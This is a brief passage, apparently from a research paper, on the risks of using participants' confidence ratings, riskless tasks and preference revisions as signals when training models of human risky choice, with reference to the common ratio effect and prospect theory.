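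Confidence would be a risky signal to train on without the reasons behind it. If a researcher tried to remove errors from the 2026 data by dropping every choice with a rating below 50, the common ratio effect among the remaining choices would rise from 17 to 19 points. The learned weighting curve would then bend more, and the researcher would take the result to be the person's considered preference. Riskless tasks have the opposite problem. Training on them as examples of pure error would teach the model that people's errors follow prospect theory, when some participants had only mistaken the task for a gamble. Revisions are the most direct of these signals, but they have to come from people who have seen the conflict explained, so they are expensive to collect in the quantities that networks need.
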